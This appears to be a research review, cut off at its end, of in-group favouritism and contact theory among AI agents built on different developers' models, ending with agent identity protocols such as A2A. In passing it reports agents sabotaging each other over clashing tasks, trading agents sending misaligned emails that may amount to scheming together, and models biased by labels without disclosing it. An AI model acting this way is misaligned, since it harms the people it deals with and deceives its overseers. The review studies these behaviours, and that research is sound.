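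Lee estimates that each percentage point of favouritism adds about 0.012 to the gap after 500 turns. This seems too high for the main runs, where LLaMA's 12 points of favouritism would have produced a gap of about 0.14, but the actual gap was 0.033.

Lee also expects longer runs to produce larger gaps, because the gaps were still growing when the simulations ended. They would probably keep growing for a while, but trust could not exceed 1 and the agents hardly ever did anything to lower it, so outsiders' scores should eventually catch up under these rules. A real platform will have different rules for updating trust, so how the agents behaved in each meeting is the finding most likely to carry over.

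### Scarcity and rivalry

In another condition, Lee let each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The gap was smaller for all six models than it had been without the limit, and for OLMo it disappeared. People who think conflicting interests cause hostility might have expected this scarcity to increase favouritism.

This is a weak test of Sherif's theory, because the agents had less to give but were not competing for a prize. Lee also tried a prompt telling agents that the groups were competing and that sticking together could bring an advantage. Four of the six models then showed smaller trust gaps, in three cases because their agents complimented nearly everybody. But Qwen3 agents, which had hardly gossiped under the neutral prompt, also began to gossip, and did so about 7 percentage points more often when they met outsiders. Talk of rivalry may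 therefore bring out hostility in some models while reducing measured favouritism.

### When agents can keep the points

Lee's agents gave up nothing by being nice to insiders, except in the scarcity condition, where they gave up a chance to be nice to somebody else. Chen tested what happens when being generous means keeping fewer points for oneself. Eight agents on the same model, in two arbitrary groups, played ten rounds in which each divided ten points between an insider and an outsider. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten more points. It had to give all ten away in one version and could keep some in the other.

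Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's, and separated two influences on it. The label effect is how much favouritism visible labels add when the agent has no history with anyone. The history effect is how much the ten rounds add when the labels are visible anyway. Here are the results for seven of the 18 models:

| Model | Label effect, free giving | Label effect, costly giving | History effect, costly giving |
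|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect of about 3 points or more when giving did not reduce an agent's own points. Among these models, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves.

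Part of the original effect came from the wording. In the version where agents had no points of their own at stake, the instructions said that they would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of splits that gave everything to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. When agents could also keep points, such splits disappeared. The old criticism that Tajfel's participants were just following hints in the set-up seems to apply well to language models.

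In the costly version, history usually mattered more than the label. The history effect was about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It grew with the number of rounds, though on GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to its maximum after two. History also affected how agents treated newcomers who had a group label but had never dealt with anyone. On GPT-4.1 mini, this effect was 3.5 points, almost as large as for peers the agent knew.

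These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the effects of label and history, because agents on most models gave away more points once they had a history. An agent that always gives insiders three-quarters of what it gives away would split four points 3 to 1, a difference of 2, and eight points 6 to 2, a difference of 4, even though it is no more partial. But increased generosity cannot explain why some histories made agents favour outsiders.

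### What agents have seen their group do

To find out which part of the history mattered, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones, using four scripts. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everybody shared equally. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group favoured itself, but the agent now had to deal with an insider who had been stingy towards it and an outsider who had been generous. The next table shows favouritism in points under each script when labels were hidden. A negative number means the agent favoured the outsider.

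| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone shared equally | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
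| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Agents treated insiders and outsiders almost equally after watching equal sharing. When they had watched their own group favour the other side, agents on all 18 models favoured it too. Chen concludes that agents have no fixed loyalty to their group and conform to what they have seen it do. This should help operators, because agents should copy fair treatment as readily as favouritism.

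Some of this favouritism may be repayment rather than conformity. If groups favour themselves, insiders have usually been generous to an agent and outsiders stingy, so an agent that only returns favours will look loyal to its group. The last column suggests that agents respond to how a particular individual treated them. With the 11 stronger OpenAI models, a generous outsider received more than a stingy insider, even though the groups otherwise favoured themselves, but with the four smallest, the insider still received more. Repayment cannot explain why agents favour newcomers who share their label, because a newcomer has never given them anything.

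Good individual records will help most if agents mostly repay individuals for how they behaved, but if agents mostly conform, the operator has to prevent favouritism from becoming the visible norm. Chen's results suggest doing both, since the stronger models track individual records well but still use the group's behaviour to judge strangers.

### New names and hidden labels

Chen also tested whether agents stay biased when their group labels are hidden. Agents with a history of favouritism kept favouring insiders, but they could still recognise each other by name and remember who belonged to which group. When Chen also gave the two candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. New names made little difference on most models if the labels stayed visible.

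Hiding labels therefore works best from the start. If agents have already learned that an agent runs on DeepSeek, removing the developer's name from later messages will not make them forget it. Giving every agent a new name would hide which one runs on DeepSeek, but it would also erase the individual records that help agents judge each other fairly.

### The newest models in live play

Three of the newest models Chen tested, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly in live play. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. An operator that tested these models only with copies of themselves would conclude that they have no group bias.

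The scripted histories show that this can be misleading. Astra and Sonnet favoured insiders by more than 5 points after seeing groups favour themselves. Astra's agents had always begun with equal shares, so they had never seen anything else. Astra favoured insiders by just 0.2 points when Chen showed it only its own scripted past favouritism, but by 5.0 points when it saw only other agents' favouritism.

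Opus, by contrast, copied its group's generosity towards outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism towards insiders. So an even split in live play can come from a model that resists favouritism or from one that has not yet encountered any. The difference would matter once such agents joined a platform where others already favoured their own group. Chen ran only a short version of the study on Claude models and left out Anthropic's most capable one, so it is unclear how common Opus's resistance is.

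### After a betrayal

Chen next had two members of an agent's own group mistreat it for five scripted rounds while the others went along. Afterwards, agents on every OpenAI model said they identified more with the other group than with their own. On most models, they also gave less to members of their own group who had taken no part in the mistreatment, usually keeping the points rather than giving them to the other group.

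Chen then compared four responses: the offenders did nothing, they apologised, they returned the points, or the rest of their group publicly reprimanded them. The table shows how strongly agents identified with their own group compared with the other group fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, on a scale from −6 to +6.

| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
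| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

A reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The victims did not forgive the offenders themselves, and agents running on the stronger models still gave them almost nothing.

The victim in this experiment belonged to the same group as the offenders. Chen did not test whether a reprimand would also reassure a victim from another group, so the result does not show that in-group policing would work between agents from different developers. Repairing an agent's ties to its own group can also increase bias. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards insiders was 2.3 points when the offenders did nothing and 9.3 points after a reprimand.

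Mistreatment by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism. GPT-4o agents favoured insiders more, and GPT-5.1 agents favoured them less. When there was also a neutral third group, many agents, including all those on GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra, gave up three of their ten points to leave their group, and most of those who left joined the neutral one. So mistreatment by another group does not reliably make AI agents more loyal to their own, at least when they can move to a third group.

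### One generous member

When one member of a group won a tournament and shared the prize with the others, agents did not treat the whole group better, contrary to what Chen expected. On all but the two smallest models, the amount that agents gave to other members of the group changed by no more than 0.15 points. Sharing did improve how agents treated the winner. On GPT-5.6 Terra, agents gave nothing to a winner who had cheated, but gave 5.6 points to one who had cheated and then shared the prize.

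One member's bad behaviour did not harm the group's reputation either. A member caught cheating received nothing on 14 of the 15 models, and treatment of the other members changed by less than one point on 14 of the 15. Chen's explanation is that agents change their view of an individual after a single act but infer a norm from repeated behaviour.

If agents judge outsiders in the same way, they will generalise only weakly from one outsider, as people did in the field trials. The experiment did not test this because the generous winner was an insider. With some models, agents were also already giving insiders nearly everything they could, so generosity could have little effect.

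### Whose mistakes agents copy

Agents can also favour insiders by believing them too readily. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, such as comparing line lengths and answering science questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly by itself, then asked them again after showing it seven scripted answers from supposed peers. In the simplest version, all seven answers were the same wrong one.

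Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. The labels were arbitrary colours, model families, or "AI" and "human", and the next table averages over all three kinds. In some versions, one of the seven peers dissented by giving the right answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Peers without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
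| Insiders | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Insiders, with an insider dissenting | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Insiders, with an outsider dissenting | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Outsiders | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Outsiders, with an outsider dissenting | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Outsiders, with an insider dissenting | 5.2% | 3.9% |

A majority influenced models slightly more when it came from their own group, and its influence fell by a larger amount when it came from another group. Models resisted outsiders most when groups were defined by arbitrary colours, copying only 4.2 percent of the outsiders' mistakes. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people went along with a wrong majority 32 percent of the time without group labels, 58 percent when it came from their own group and 8 percent when it came from another.

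The model-family results are the closest to the case of agents from different developers. Models copied 16.4 percent of their own family's mistakes and 6.9 percent of another family's. The increase for their own family was not statistically significant, apparently because one small Llama model conformed less under every kind of label. The other family was always GPT, so the lower figure may partly reflect what the models had learned about GPT rather than a general distrust of outsiders.

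In this experiment, a dissenter from the model's own group made almost no difference, and a dissenter from outside the group made the model more likely to copy the group's mistake. Among people, one dissenter greatly reduces conformity. If six Claude agents approved faulty code and one Gemini agent pointed out the fault, the objection might make another Claude agent more likely to approve the code. No one has tested this example, and the study did not include Claude or Gemini models, but such an effect would weaken one reason for using mixed teams, which is that outsiders can catch mistakes.

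Most of these effects shrank or disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The one clear exception was that an insider's dissent still made models less likely to copy outsiders' mistakes. An operator that turns off reasoning to save money may therefore bring back some of the bias.

Distrusting outsiders looked useful here only because the majority was always wrong. *Truth or Tribe* also tested peers that gave right answers. Agents based on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 improved when such a peer had a similar persona, but largely ignored it when its persona was dissimilar. When the researchers hid the personas, the bias mostly disappeared. Caticha and colleagues gave some of their simulated agents the same bias, so that they trusted speakers more for sharing their label.

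### Mixed groups with visible model names

Del Giudice and colleagues let agents from different developers interact, whereas Lee and Chen put copies of one model together and the peers in Soffer and colleagues' study followed a script. Each of Del Giudice's groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader. Each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two peers of its choice. The group succeeded if at least three-quarters of its members voted for the same candidate. In another game, they voted on whom to remove. No agent gained anything by helping its own model family.

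The researchers mapped which agents adopted whose votes, looked for clusters, and scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Without labels, the score never exceeded 0.08. With true family names, it was 0.24 to 0.53 when agents chose a leader and 0.55 to 0.76 when they voted to remove each other.

When the researchers shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one, the clusters mostly followed the false names. A Qwen agent labelled as Gemma tended to align with other agents labelled Gemma, so the clusters did not depend on a shared underlying model. Agents also formed clusters when the researchers replaced the family names with colours.

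The clusters may come partly from agents looking for a way to agree. When nothing else distinguishes the candidates, "let's all vote for a Qwen agent" is a natural suggestion, even without any ill will towards Gemma. But labelled groups in these games took about 30 percent more rounds on average and succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for groups without labels. Similar clusters formed when groups answered difficult science questions, and labelled groups got fewer of those right.

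*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied trading agents that emailed each other and found no clear effect of sharing a model provider. When one language model classified the emails, the odds that an email was misaligned were 12 percent higher between agents with the same provider, a difference that could easily be chance. When a GPT model classified them, the odds were 71 percent higher, which was statistically significant. Favouritism could raise or lower these odds, because agents that favour each other might scheme together more or deceive each other less.

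Real developers' names may also have effects that invented ones lack. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which labels biased models' judgements, often without the models mentioning it, and in which Claude models favoured Anthropic. Experiments that use invented names like Kappa and Tilon cannot detect a preference for a real developer.

### Why the studies disagree

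Lee found some bias in every model once labels were visible, but Chen found none in several of the newest models. Del Giudice and colleagues found that labels alone split a group, while Chen found that labels do little without a history. Four differences between the experiments explain much of this disagreement.

- Costs. Compliments were free in Lee's simulation, and Del Giudice and colleagues' agents had no personal stake in who became leader. A label is likely to matter most when following it costs an agent nothing. Many everyday choices are like this, such as which of two equally good agents to ask for help, so the free versions still tell an operator something useful.
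- Wording. When Chen rewrote the prompts in four ways, the label effect in the free version varied by 3 to 5 points. In the costly version, plain prose eliminated the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini, which had been 3.8 points. Only on nine stronger models did a history effect of more than 2 points survive every wording, so a single number from a small model means little.
- Model strength. Lee's models were small, and none that Soffer and colleagues tested had more than 72 billion parameters. But stronger models are not always fairer. In Chen's study, GPT-5.6 Terra showed some of the strongest favouritism, while the tiny GPT-4.1 nano showed hardly any because it split points about evenly whatever it had seen. What improves more reliably with strength is the ability to put an individual's record ahead of its group.
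- The kind of task. Reasoning removed most of the bias when there was a right answer to find. It does not seem to do so when agents are dividing points, because o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason before they answer, had history effects of 7.2 and 5.7 points in Chen's study. Working through a problem can show that the majority is wrong, but it cannot show who deserves the points.

The disagreements also concern favouritism more than hostility. Neither Lee's study nor Chen's shows that agents would sabotage outsiders because of a label.

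No experiment has yet put frontier agents from several developers together, let them deal with each other over many rounds, and varied whether they can see who developed whom. Del Giudice and colleagues came close, but they used fairly small open models and gave the agents no individual stakes. The results for single models do not settle how such a group would behave. If the first agents to act shared equally, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would probably do the same. If a few agents from another developer began by favouring their own group, Astra and Sonnet might copy them, while Opus 5.5 might not. The same agents could end up in blocs on one platform and not on another, depending on which agents joined first.

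## Which human findings fail to carry over to AI agents

Most evidence on contact between groups comes from people, who keep their memories, worry about embarrassment and exist in only one copy. AI agents differ in all these ways, so each human finding must be checked separately. Only one experiment comes close to testing contact between groups of AI agents, and its researchers were trying to learn about people.

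### Contact in a simulated town

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) placed 25 agents, all running on the open model Mistral Small, in a virtual town and randomly divided them into two groups with no history or meaning. The agents planned their days, worked, talked and remembered what had happened.

The researchers created conflict by repeatedly inserting statements into each agent's perceptions and memory. In some runs, they wrote that the agent "strongly feels" that the other group threatens its safety and income. In others, they described a threat to its values and traditions, both threats, or neither. They ran each version ten times for three simulated days. Threats to safety and income raised hostility about twice as much as threats to values (the coefficients were 0.33 and 0.16), and adding a threat to values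 made almost no difference when there was already a threat to safety and income.

Agents met members of the other group by chance as they went about their day, and the researchers counted every such interaction that a second language model had not classified as hostile. Agents that had more of this contact in one hour committed fewer hostile acts in the next. The coefficient was −0.46, so each one-unit rise in the contact measure went with a 37 percent lower rate of hostile acts (e^−0.46 is about 0.63), though one unit is not the same as one meeting. The coefficient was −0.30 for the town as a whole, and between −0.32 and −0.61 for individual agents in three other sets of runs.

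This pattern is consistent, but it does not show that contact reduced hostility, because the researchers did not assign contact at random. For example, an agent that spends the morning serving customers in a café has plenty of harmless contact at ten o'clock and little reason to attack anyone at eleven. Over the full three days, agents with more contact were no less hostile than the others (correlation 0.01). Contact also did not predict changes in how far agents rated their own group above the other.

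In a further 160 runs, the researchers formed half of the towns' groups from agents who lived near each other, which reduced contact between the groups. Hostile acts across the town fell (coefficient −0.95), although majority groups stayed hostile. Hostile agents that seldom meet outsiders have fewer targets, so this does not show that separated agents would behave better when they did meet. Still, this is the closest the study comes to an experiment on contact, and it supports limiting ties more than encouraging them.

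The choice of model also limits the result. The researchers picked Mistral because its agents would become hostile, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 agents in early tests either refused to or never did. Newer Claude models sabotaged each other when their tasks clashed, so frontier agents can be hostile to each other, but nobody has tested whether contact reduces that hostility.

### Anxiety and empathy

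Contact between people seems to reduce prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy. There is no evidence yet that AI agents have an equivalent of either that contact can change.

In the town experiment, Abdurahman and colleagues did find something in the model that works a little like feeling threatened. They compared the model's internal activity during hostile and non-hostile behaviour and extracted the pattern that distinguished the two. Adding this pattern to the model's activity raised the average hostility of its responses from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Adding patterns taken from the threat statements also increased hostility, by a smaller 0.55 to 0.78 SD.

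The researchers did not test whether contact weakens these patterns, and it was unlikely to do so in their set-up because they kept reminding the agents of the threat. The agents' reports of how threatened they felt hardly changed over the three days. So if contact did reduce hostility in the town, it probably did so in some way other than by making the agents feel less threatened. An agent with several polite exchanges in its recent memory may just continue in the same style.

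Organisers of human programmes work hard to make people comfortable because, as *GroupEnvoy* (2026) notes, anxious people often avoid outsiders. An operator that copies this, for example by giving agents time for small talk, may be treating a problem the agents do not have.

### Memories that operators can delete or copy

Six months after Mousa's football league, many of the Christian players were still training with Muslims, but an AI agent may forget a good experience within an hour. Meeting somebody does not change the agent's underlying model, so anything it gains from the meeting exists only as text in the current conversation or a memory file. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists the lack of human-like memory and independent learning among recent criticisms of using such agents to stand in for people.

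An operator can erase the effect of contact by deleting an agent's memory file, or copy the file to a thousand agents, which then all start with a friendship or grudge based on another agent's experience. People also pick up opinions from others, but they usually know that those opinions come from someone else's experience.

Whoever manages an agent's memory largely determines how long its contact with other agents lasts and whether it gives bad meetings more weight than good ones, as humans tend to. A memory file that records one late delivery and leaves out ten uneventful ones would produce this bias in an agent that had none of its own.

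### Many copies of one model

In the field trials, goodwill towards one outsider carried over only weakly to others. This is often sensible for people, because knowing one member of a large group tells them little about the rest. Copies of a model are more alike, so the finding may not apply to them.

Suppose half of all models cheat in 40 percent of deals and the other half in 2 percent, and every copy of a model cheats equally often. A copy of an unfamiliar model then has a 21 percent chance of cheating. If it cheats, the chance that the next copy of that model will cheat rises to about 38 percent. If each agent's honesty were independent of the others', that chance would stay at 21 percent.

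Giving every stranger a fresh start is thus worse advice for dealing with copies of a model than with people. But copies can have different instructions, tools and principals, and a dishonest principal can make an otherwise honest model cheat, so a useful record would include these details along with the model's name. Contact with a variety of agents is also harder to arrange. In one of the trials Lowe reviewed, Hindus changed their beliefs about Muslims in general only after working with several different Muslims. Meeting several copies that have the same instructions is closer to meeting one agent several times.

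Copies also change together when they talk. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave groups of eight copies of a Qwen model private briefs about how to spend a budget. After 30 rounds of conversation, the copies answered a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Summed over five traits, their answers had shifted about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had the same briefs but never talked.

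Copies that reasoned alone for the same number of steps showed about three-quarters of this shift, and the remaining difference could be chance. A trial of contact between agents should therefore include agents that work alone for equally long, or experimenters may mistake the effects of a longer history for effects of contact. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that each group of interacting copies counts as only one observation. An experimenter who puts 1,000 Claude agents and 1,000 Gemini agents on one platform has run one trial, however many times they meet.

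### Groups that change overnight

Contact changes people one at a time, and the results can last for generations. The medieval ports Jha studied were still unusually peaceful two centuries after the trade that made them peaceful had ended. A developer, however, can change all its agents at once by replacing the model.

Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, tried to apply contact theory to training. They wrote 108,000 prompts based on different forms of social contact, then trained LLaMA 2 to give unbiased answers to such prompts. Its measured bias fell by up to 40 percent after one pass through the training data. The model did not meet anyone, and the biases concerned human groups, so this was ordinary retraining with prompts based on a psychological theory. But it suggests that a developer could reduce a bias across all its agents much faster than any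 contact programme could.

Switching models can also make things worse. In Chen's tests, labels alone produced strong favouritism on GPT-5.6 Terra when giving was free, but none on GPT-6 Astra, though both come from OpenAI. If a platform switched from Astra to Terra, years of fair dealing by "OpenAI agents" would be a poor guide to how the new agents would behave. Records of past behaviour should name the exact model, and other agents should trust old records less when the model changes.

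### Labels and shared identities

People usually guess one another's group from a name, an accent or a face. A platform can identify an agent's group much more accurately than that if it confirms the agent's identity with the developer, but much less accurately if it lets agents describe themselves. People also lie about their group, as medieval merchants did about their home towns, but an agent can change its name in every message.

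Agents respond to a false label as they would to a true one, as long as they believe it. Del Giudice's agents formed clusters around false model names, and the bias in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* appeared or disappeared depending on what agents believed about the other side. An agent might therefore get better terms from Claude agents just by claiming to be Claude.

Gaertner and Dovidio's idea of giving rivals a shared identity may carry over well, at least for strangers. In one of Chen's experiments, agents read a scripted account in which they had moved to a new group, then divided points between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the stranger from the new group. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the difference was 9.8 points out of 10.

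This suggests that a shared team name could reduce bias between developers' agents almost immediately, but that the next change of team could undo the improvement. Some models were more loyal to individuals. For example, GPT-6 Astra agents kept giving points to old colleagues who had been generous to them, while Terra agents switched to their new colleagues.

Asking agents which group they feel part of would not have revealed any of this. Between 79 and 89 percent of agents on Terra and two other models still said they preferred their old group while giving their points to the new one. In another experiment, no agent on GPT-4.1 or Astra said it would leave its group after mistreatment by another, yet all of them paid to leave when they could. Attitude surveys predict people's behavior imperfectly, and they seem to predict agents' behavior less well.

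### Friendship and duty

Organisers of human contact programmes are usually pleased when participants become friends and do each other favours. People do these favours at their own expense, but an agent that accepts a worse price from a supplier's agent because they have worked well together is spending its principal's money.

Friendship is a doubtful goal for AI agents, even though it is one of the best outcomes of contact between people. A better goal is for agents to deal fairly with each other without forming loyalties.

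Some models may be easy to win over. Chen had the richest of the other groups invite agents to join it. 93 percent of GPT-4o agents accepted, but no more than 3 percent of agents on six stronger models did. None of the three Claude models accepted more than 2 percent of the time. Accepting was not disloyal, because the groups were arbitrary and the agents had no principal. But an operator might want to know how its agents respond to such offers before it lets them mix freely.

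### Larger groups and faster ones

A contact programme that works for 40 people has a reasonable chance of working for 400, but the same may not be true for AI agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play a game in which two of them, picked at random, each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five encounters.

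To study very large populations, the researchers measured how likely each of four language models was to choose each word in every possible state of its memory (there are 1,365). They then ran simulations using those probabilities. The populations nearly always settled on one word, but the choice often differed from what individual agents preferred:

- A slight preference could become much stronger.
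- A population could develop a preference that its members did not have. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, groups of ten 72 percent, groups of 100 98 percent, and groups of 1,000 every time.
- A population could reverse its members' preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

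The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. An operator that tests ten agents may therefore see different outcomes, even though 10,000 of the same agents would always reach the same one.

This game has no in-groups and no way to harm anyone, so it does not show that large populations form blocs. Favouritism can also shrink as groups grow. Chen found that a shared history added 5.95 points of favouritism on GPT-4.1 mini with two agents per group but 3.49 with nine, apparently because the agents found it harder to work out from names which group each agent belonged to.

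Flint and colleagues studied populations of agents that all ran on the same model. Given the choice between "her" and "his", the Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while the GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", even though individual agents on all four models had nearly the same tendencies. If each developer's agents form their habits separately, they may clash when they first meet without any ill will. The study included no mixed populations, so it doesn't show how one would behave.

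The speed at which agents interact makes all this harder to manage. The staff of a 16-week computer course have time to notice a quarrel and step in. On a platform with 100,000 meetings a day between groups, a failure rate of one in a thousand would still mean 100 bad meetings a day. Agents can record them all in their memory files before a person has read about the first.

### Agents that have read the experiments

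AI agents that behave like the people in a famous study may be repeating what they learned about it in training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this criticism of an earlier word-matching experiment by some of the researchers behind the group-size study. They gave the experiment's instructions to 14 language models and asked whether the set-up resembled anything familiar. Most of the models identified a coordination game and stated that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Many also predicted that everyone would settle on the same choice.

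Language models often recognise the experiments they are put in. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviews 576 simulation studies that used language models. Given only the instructions, six recent models correctly identified the experiment about 65 percent of the time. The figure was about 95 percent for games about dividing a sum, which most resemble the point-sharing tasks in studies of favouritism. Older models averaged 51 percent in an earlier check of 39 papers, so better models may recognise experiments more often. When the researchers repeated five well-known experiments with stricter controls, the reported effects often vanished or reversed.

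This also weakens one argument for trusting the simulated town. Abdurahman and colleagues checked its realism by having agents hire each other. The agents favoured attractive candidates and discriminated against those with foreign accents, as people do. A model trained on text about hiring discrimination might do the same.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that all the models they questioned treated the game as one against a single partner, so they were not trying to bring about agreement across a population. A small, stubborn minority could also overturn a word the whole population had agreed on, and some Llama populations abandoned their agreed word without any such minority. Models repeating a textbook result would not behave this way. But they concede that the data leakage criticism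 may be right about games with famous outcomes. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models cited the research literature as the basis for their choices.

Chen's scripted histories are a better answer for favouritism. An agent reciting Tajfel would favour its own group, but agents on all 18 models favoured the other group after seeing members of their own group do so. This is only a partial answer, because the agents could have been reciting Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s, which are also famous and showed people agreeing with a majority that was obviously wrong.

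An operator may not need to settle whether an agent picked up its favouritism from a textbook, because the favouritism harms outsiders just as much either way. However, an agent that recognises a psychology experiment may behave differently when it is negotiating a delivery date. Tests that resemble the agents' normal work would therefore be more informative than more experiments in which agents divide points between groups labelled Blue and Gold.

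### Findings that look sturdier

The human findings that do not depend on feelings are the best candidates to carry over. An agent can work out that a rival's success will prevent its own without feeling anything about the rival. That is probably why three copies of Claude with clashing tasks fought much as Sherif would have predicted. The value of a good individual record should carry over too.

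Agents also respond strongly to observed norms, perhaps more than people do, and so risk copying the wrong behavior. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether a newcomer can distinguish a rule the community enforces, such as ending messages with a smiley face, from one member's habit of writing in lower case. An agent that cannot do this might mistake a single agent's refusal to deal with outsiders for the custom of the whole platform.

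The evidence on several other findings is thinner:

| Human finding | Does it hold for AI agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact works better with support from authority | Probably | An operator can put its rules in every agent's prompt, though agents may follow them less closely in long conversations |
| Contact works better between equals | Unknown | Nobody has varied agents' status and measured the effect |
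| One dissenter weakens the pull of a majority | Apparently not | A dissenter from the same group made almost no difference in most tests |
| One member's generosity improves the group's standing | Apparently not | Agents on most models rewarded only the generous member |
| People try to join richer groups | Apparently not | On 14 of 15 models, agents took at most 10 percent of free offers to change group |
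| Members of a minority favour their own group more | Yes, on one small model | A shared history added 5.8 points of favouritism in a group of three and 4.3 in a group of nine |
| People judge a cheat from their own group more harshly than one from outside | No | Agents on several models were 1 to 4.3 points more lenient towards their own |

The leniency in the last row could be a problem for in-group policing. However, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models almost always gave up a point to disown a member of their group who had cheated in a tournament, as did Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so only 12 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, which was the most reluctant of the models Chen tested to favour its own group, never did.

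## Protocol rules and incentives for agents from different developers

A platform operator can act on these findings only through rules about what an agent must reveal, who chooses its partners, who keeps its record and who is liable when it misbehaves. Protocols that agents already use set some of these rules, although their designers mostly wanted to make agents compatible and hard to impersonate.

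### What current protocols specify

The most widely supported protocol is Agent2Agent (A2A). Google launched it in April 2025 and then gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, back the protocol, and Huawei's phone assistant uses it to pass tasks to apps. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. Before the move, A2A's governance page listed eight companies, including Microsoft, Cisco, Salesforce and SAP, with one seat each on the steering committee.

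Under A2A, an agent that offers services publishes an agent card, a small file that other agents can fetch. The card must give the agent's name, version, skills and web address. It may also give the name and website of the organisation that provides the agent, but the specification has no field for the underlying model. If a travel firm builds its booking agent on Claude, the card would normally name the travel firm. Other agents see the model developer's name only if somebody adds it, for example in the agent's description.

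A card can carry a digital signature, which lets others check who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but signing is optional. The card describes only the agent that receives a request. The agent making the request identifies itself with whatever credentials the receiver requires, so two agents in the same deal may know quite different things about each other.

Other systems deal with identity, search and reputation:

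- The Agent Name Service ties an agent's identity to a web domain, a certificate and a public log. The Linux Foundation (2026) took it on in November with support from 11 organisations. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the specifications as drafts, and a technical steering committee guides the work.
- KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, extends existing open identity standards to agent protocols. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced the name in April.
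- The Agent Directory Service lets agents search a network of servers for others with a particular skill. Cisco runs a working version.
- Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for three public registries on blockchains, which hold agents' identities, feedback from clients and independent checks of agents' work. Nobody has to approve a new entry.

*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways for agents to find each other. It found no standard that lets directories of different designs exchange entries, and no agreed starting point for trust. A certificate can show who controls a web domain, but not whether the agent behind it is trustworthy.

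### Who chooses the partners

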